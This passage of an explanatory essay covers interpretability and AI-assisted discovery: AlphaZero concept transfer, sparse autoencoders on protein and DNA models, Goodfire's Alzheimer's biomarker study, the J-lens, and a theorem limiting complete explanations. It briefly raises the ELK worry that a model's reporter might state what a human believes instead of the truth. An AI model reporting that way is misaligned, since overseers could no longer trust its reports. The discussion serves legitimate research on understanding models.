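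Heidari and Mohseni's rules would avoid much of this delay, because people could use a verified result immediately, as doctors do with lithium, while others tried to explain it. They also accept that a genuine emergency might justify handing the research itself entirely to AI, if the public or its representatives openly agreed and researchers later gave priority to understanding the results. They acknowledge that explaining one discovery would still take time away from finding another.

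Labels for whether authors understand a result would be harder to check than a Lean proof, because understanding comes in degrees and authors might claim it to make their paper look better. Heidari and Mohseni suggest relying on occasions when scientists already have to answer questions, such as talks, examinations and replies to reviewers. This would make it easier to catch an author who can repeat an AI's explanation but can't answer a new question about it.

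### Why drugs and policies have no proof checker

Before Alpöge's proof, computers had confirmed that trillions of the zeta function's zeros lay on Riemann's line. Mathematicians did not accept this as a proof, because an unchecked zero might lie off the line. A clinical trial also provides evidence only from the cases it examines, and it examines far fewer.

A proof can cover infinitely many cases because the definitions and rules settle all of them. Nobody has a comparably complete description of the human body. Researchers could write equations for how the body breaks down a drug, and Lean could check a proof that the drug never reaches a dangerous level under those equations. But such a proof for terfenadine would not have protected patients who also took ketoconazole unless the equations included ketoconazole's effect on the liver enzyme that breaks down terfenadine.

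The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. Real water never moves infinitely fast, so a proof that the equations allow infinite speed would show that they can stop describing a real fluid. People would still need experiments to find out how the fluid behaves where the equations fail.

Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, whose meaning number theorists agree on, a policy claim such as "this tax is good for the country" has no agreed formal statement to prove. Lean could in principle check a proof that a tax schedule maximizes equality multiplied by productivity in a precisely defined game. Voters could still reject that goal or doubt that real workers behave like those in the game. Even a game that matched real workers could stop matching them once the tax took effect, because people change their behavior in response to policy (the Lucas critique).

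## Recovering explanations from inside a model

No proof checker can certify a drug or a tax, so it would help to know what led an AI system to propose it. Language models often leave this out of their explanations, but researchers can also examine the numbers inside a model, which is called interpretability. They used this approach to trace how Claude adds 36 and 59. In a few cases, it has revealed ideas that were new to the researchers.

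### Chess ideas that grandmasters could learn

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself. Its network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win, and a search program uses these estimates to look ahead. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reported that many human chess concepts were present in the network's internal numbers, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

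A program that plays better than any person may use ideas that people have no name for. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%.

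Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for unnamed ideas of this kind. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal state, which they could write as a list of weights, v. They took positions where AlphaZero preferred one line of play to another, and recorded the internal state after each move of the preferred line (z⁺) and of the rejected one (z⁻). They then searched for weights that satisfied

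v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, while keeping the total size of the weights small so that each concept depended on only a few of the network's numbers.

This search produces many directions, most of them useless to a person, so the researchers applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet know the concept and trained it on positions that illustrate it. They kept the concept if this version then chose the right moves in new positions more often than after training on unrelated ones.
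- **Novelty.** They fed the network positions from AlphaZero's games and from games between strong human players, and found the main directions in which its internal state varied for each set. They kept a concept if AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than the human games did.

The second filter can only show that an idea is rare in the human games the researchers used. A grandmaster might know the idea but seldom get the chance to play it.

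Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, without any explanation in words, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* reports that all four improved, by about 6 to 42 percentage points. There were so few puzzles that the smallest gain amounted to roughly one more correct answer.

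The human study also had no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's general style. The researchers call the study preliminary and a proof of concept. Still, the players were among the best in the world and had little left to learn from ordinary puzzles.

The study went further than the ELK researchers had asked, since they did not expect an honest reporter to teach people new concepts. But nobody can be sure that the grandmasters learned the concept the network uses. A player could solve the new puzzles by following a different idea that leads to the same moves, much as a human simulator can give the same answers as a direct translator.

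### Splitting a protein model's state into features

Schut and colleagues searched for concepts behind particular choices. A sparse autoencoder is a more general tool that rewrites a model's whole internal state as a short list of active features. Lindsey and colleagues used a related method to study Claude. Biologists now apply sparse autoencoders to protein language models, which learn to predict missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as chatbots learn to predict words.

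A protein model represents each amino acid in a sequence as a list of numbers. Like Claude's neurons, these numbers are hard to interpret one at a time, as the review *From conservation scores to language models* explains. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* describes how to split them into features in a small model that predicts how much heat nanobodies can withstand:

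1. **Record the states.** The researchers ran 100,000 nanobody sequences through the model and recorded the 320 numbers in its last layer for each amino acid. Call this list x.
2. **Compute the features.** The autoencoder has 10,240 features. Each one multiplies the 320 numbers by its own weights, adds them up with a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. The results are z₁, z₂ and so on.
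3. **Rebuild the state.** Each feature also has a direction dᵢ, which is another list of 320 numbers. The autoencoder calculates x′ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ, where b is a fixed starting point.
4. **Train.** Training reduces (average squared difference between x and x′) + λ × Σ|zᵢ|, where λ sets how strongly to discourage active features.

The last term makes the list short. Suppose a state is the pair of numbers (3, 4), and the autoencoder has the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the state exactly by setting the first feature to 3 and the second to 4, with a penalty of 7λ. It could also do so by setting the third feature to 5 and the others to zero, with a penalty of only 5λ. Training favours the second solution, and if the third direction corresponds to something in biology, the state now has a simple description.

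To find out what a feature represents, researchers compare where it is active with databases of known proteins. Suppose a feature is active on 100 amino acids, 80 of which lie in zinc-binding sites, and the database lists 200 amino acids in such sites. The feature is then right 80% of the time when active, and it is active on 40% of the amino acids in zinc-binding sites. In 2025, Onkar Gujral and colleagues at MIT had a language model make this kind of comparison and describe the features in plain English. They found features that matched protein families and functions.

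A feature that closely matches zinc binding may be responding to something else. Proteins often hold zinc with the amino acid cysteine, so the feature might be active whenever a protein has a certain pattern of cysteines, even if the protein doesn't bind zinc. With 10,240 features and hundreds of possible labels, some matches will also arise by chance. Researchers can catch these by testing each match on proteins they did not use to find it.

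For example, the developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, found a feature associated with prophages, which are viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's own. *LAMBDA* tested the feature on other genomes. In some it was active in the right regions, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. As a prophage detector it scored 0.636 on average, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a classifier built on the same model. The label "prophage" was therefore roughly right, but someone who relied on it in an unfamiliar genome could easily make mistakes.

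The choice of scores used to identify features also matters. *GOLF*, a study of mutations in the protein myocilin, looked for features associated with harmful mutations by using the features to predict scores from another AI model, EVE. If EVE scores some mutations wrongly, a feature could match those scores because it reflects the same error.

Even if a feature is labeled correctly, the model may not use it for a given prediction. A protein model might represent zinc binding to predict missing amino acids but not use it to predict heat resistance. To find out, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the prediction changes.

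### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

The interpretability company Goodfire has used these methods to get a new medical hypothesis from a model. Its paper *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) examines Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model built by the company Prima Mente. Prima Mente trained Pleiades on human DNA, including the fragments that dying cells release into the blood, and on methylation, the chemical tags on DNA that help control which genes are active. It then trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to recognise Alzheimer's disease, using blood from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

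Goodfire's researchers first trained simple models, called probes, to predict facts about a DNA fragment from Pleiades's internal state. The probes showed that Pleiades represented both methylation and fragment length, but not which of them the diagnosis depended on. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder to separate that state into features, and estimated how much each feature affected the classifier's output. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

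The researchers had expected methylation to matter most because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's. Cancer researchers already use fragment lengths for early detection, but according to Goodfire, nobody had systematically tried them for Alzheimer's.

To test the idea without Pleiades, the researchers calculated seven statistics about fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 measurements. They ran a selection procedure on 100 random resamples of the 81 people and kept the 11 measurements that were chosen at least 90 times. They used these 11 in a logistic regression to estimate the chance of disease. They also built similar models from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the DNA came from, then tested all the models on 25 people from a separate study.

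| Measurements in the model | AUC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length did better than guessing (0.5), but the intervals are so wide that it may be no better than methylation. The combined model scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, so it does not seem to detect nervous system damage in general.

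Goodfire presents this as an early proof of concept and says validation in larger groups is under way. No independent team appears to have confirmed the hypothesis yet. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Pleiades detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with 89% success, or 97% when combined with protein tests. Those figures are for the whole model, which could be accurate even if fragment length had nothing to do with Alzheimer's.

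For now, the main benefit is that researchers know what to measure next. They can study fragment length in thousands of people with an ordinary statistical model, just as chemists could test the substructures behind an antibiotic score.

### Reading what a language model might say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool for reading a model's internal states, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the J-lens measures how a model's internal activity affects what it later writes, averaged over many contexts. This identifies concepts the model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not it does.

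For example, a pattern of activity might make the model more likely to write "Texas" later in many different texts. If the same pattern appears while the model works out the capital of the state containing Dallas, the lens would show "Texas", even if the model writes only "Austin".

A probe can find information that a model holds but never uses, as Goodfire's probes could have done with methylation. The J-lens is built from effects on the output, so its readings are more likely to reflect what the model uses. It also does not learn from people's judgments, unlike the reporter in the SmartVault. However, a model may represent what its reader believes as well as what is true. If the lens showed "safe" in the SmartVault, it might reflect the reader's belief or the truth.

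Because the lens averages over many contexts, it can also be wrong about a particular one. Researchers can check a reading by changing the internal state. Lindsey and colleagues did this for the Dallas question, using features instead of the J-lens. When they replaced the features for Texas with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. Such a result is good evidence that the model used the concept, though it may have used others as well.

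The J-lens cannot read much of the model's activity. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the reportable part Gurnee and colleagues found lies within a band of intermediate layers. Gurnee and colleagues compare this part to the small share of human brain activity that people can describe and reason with. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) makes the same comparison, and contrasts that share of brain activity with automatic processes such as adjusting posture. If a model learned to recognise promising molecules in a similarly automatic way, the J-lens might show only the model's conclusion.

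Outsiders have examined the work to some extent. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the experts the company invited to respond. Two of them, Dehaene and Naccache, discussed the findings with one of the researchers over several weeks, and the report changed partly in response to their questions. They are not entirely neutral, because their theory of consciousness inspired much of the research. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which suggests that the technique is not specific to Claude.

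### Can an explanation be complete?

All these methods recover only part of what a model does. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, argue that this is unavoidable for capable systems. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold:

- The AI works in a complex environment, where the right outputs are hard to specify even when the input is known.
- It performs well.
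- People can understand the explanation of its behaviour.
- The explanation is completely faithful, meaning that a computer could use it to calculate the probability of every possible output as precisely as anyone liked.

Understanding is hard to define mathematically, so the proof uses the length of an explanation instead. People cannot understand an explanation that is too long to read, so if every explanation is that long, they cannot understand any of them.

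Let C(y | x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces output y from input x. This is the Kolmogorov complexity of y given x, and the environment is complex if it is large on average. Let Q(y | x) be the probability that the AI gives to y. Leaving out a constant and a small logarithmic term, the theorem is

−log₂ Q(y | x) + (length of the explanation in bits) ≥ C(y | x).

The first term measures performance. It is 1 bit if the AI gives the right output a probability of one half, and 10 bits if the probability is 1 in 1,024.

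The proof treats the explanation as part of a computer program. With a completely faithful explanation, a computer can calculate the AI's probabilities. A standard coding method can then use those probabilities to label each output y with a string of about −log₂ Q(y | x) bits, so that likely outputs get short labels. A program that contains the explanation, the label for y and a fixed set of decoding instructions can therefore reconstruct y from x. This program must be at least C(y | x) bits long, because C(y | x) is defined as the length of the shortest program that reconstructs y from x.

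Suppose the shortest program that produces a particular output is 1,000 bits long, and the AI gives that output a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰. The output's label takes about 200 bits, so the explanation needs at least about 800. A 300-bit explanation is impossible because combining it with the label would make a program of about 500 bits, shorter than the shortest one.

The theorem is weaker when outputs are short. A program can always contain the output it has to produce, so C(y | x) is never much larger than y itself. If a model answers only "toxic" or "safe", the theorem requires almost nothing of its explanation. If the model always calls a certain molecule toxic, the statement "it calls this molecule toxic" is a completely faithful explanation for that input under Suzuki and Wang's definition, although it gives no reason. They note that researchers can treat the model's internal states as part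 of its output, which makes the outputs much longer, so the theorem can require more.

It is easier to accept their practical point that an open model's parameters and code are a completely faithful explanation of its behaviour, but one that nobody can read. Suzuki and Wang calculate that someone reading English without a break would take in about 4 billion bits a year. A model with 7 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, has 28 billion bits, which would take about seven years to read at that rate.

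The theorem does not rule out explanations that cover only part of a model's behaviour. The statement "the diagnosis depends mostly on fragment length" could be true and useful, and the theorem does not apply to it because it cannot reproduce Pleiades's outputs. Researchers can also replace the model with a simpler one, though the simpler model usually performs worse. Goodfire's logistic regression needs only 11 measurements and their weights, so people can have a complete explanation of it, though not of Pleiades.

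Suzuki and Wang conclude that governments should assume explanations of AI will always be incomplete. The theorem doesn't establish how good an incomplete explanation can be, and they leave that question to later research. A regulator may only need to know whether a model relies on one forbidden or dangerous kind of information, which is much less than a description of everything the model does.

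### What the model uses and what causes the disease

If further research proved that Pleiades detects Alzheimer's from the lengths of DNA fragments, that would explain the model's diagnoses but not why patients' fragments differ from other people's. Goodfire calls this the "interpretability-to-biology gap" and says it cannot tell from its study whether fragment length reflects the disease or something about how the data were collected.

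Differences in how blood samples are handled can be mistaken for signs of disease. If a tube stands too long before a laboratory processes it, white blood cells burst and release long pieces of DNA. A clinic that processed patients' blood faster than healthy volunteers' blood could create a difference in fragment length unrelated to Alzheimer's. Goodfire reduced this risk by ranking the regions within each person, which removes any change that affects all regions equally, but not one that affects some regions more than others.

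More interpretability research on Pleiades could not show what caused the difference, because the model would use it in the same way whatever the cause. Researchers would have to study blood samples instead. They could split samples from the same people and process them after different delays, or collect samples from healthy volunteers and wait to see who developed the disease.

If the fragments do change because of Alzheimer's, doctors could use them for diagnosis without knowing why they change. A company looking for a treatment would need to know more, because the unusual fragments might be a by-product of dying cells. In that case, a drug that restored their normal length would improve the test result without making the patient any better.
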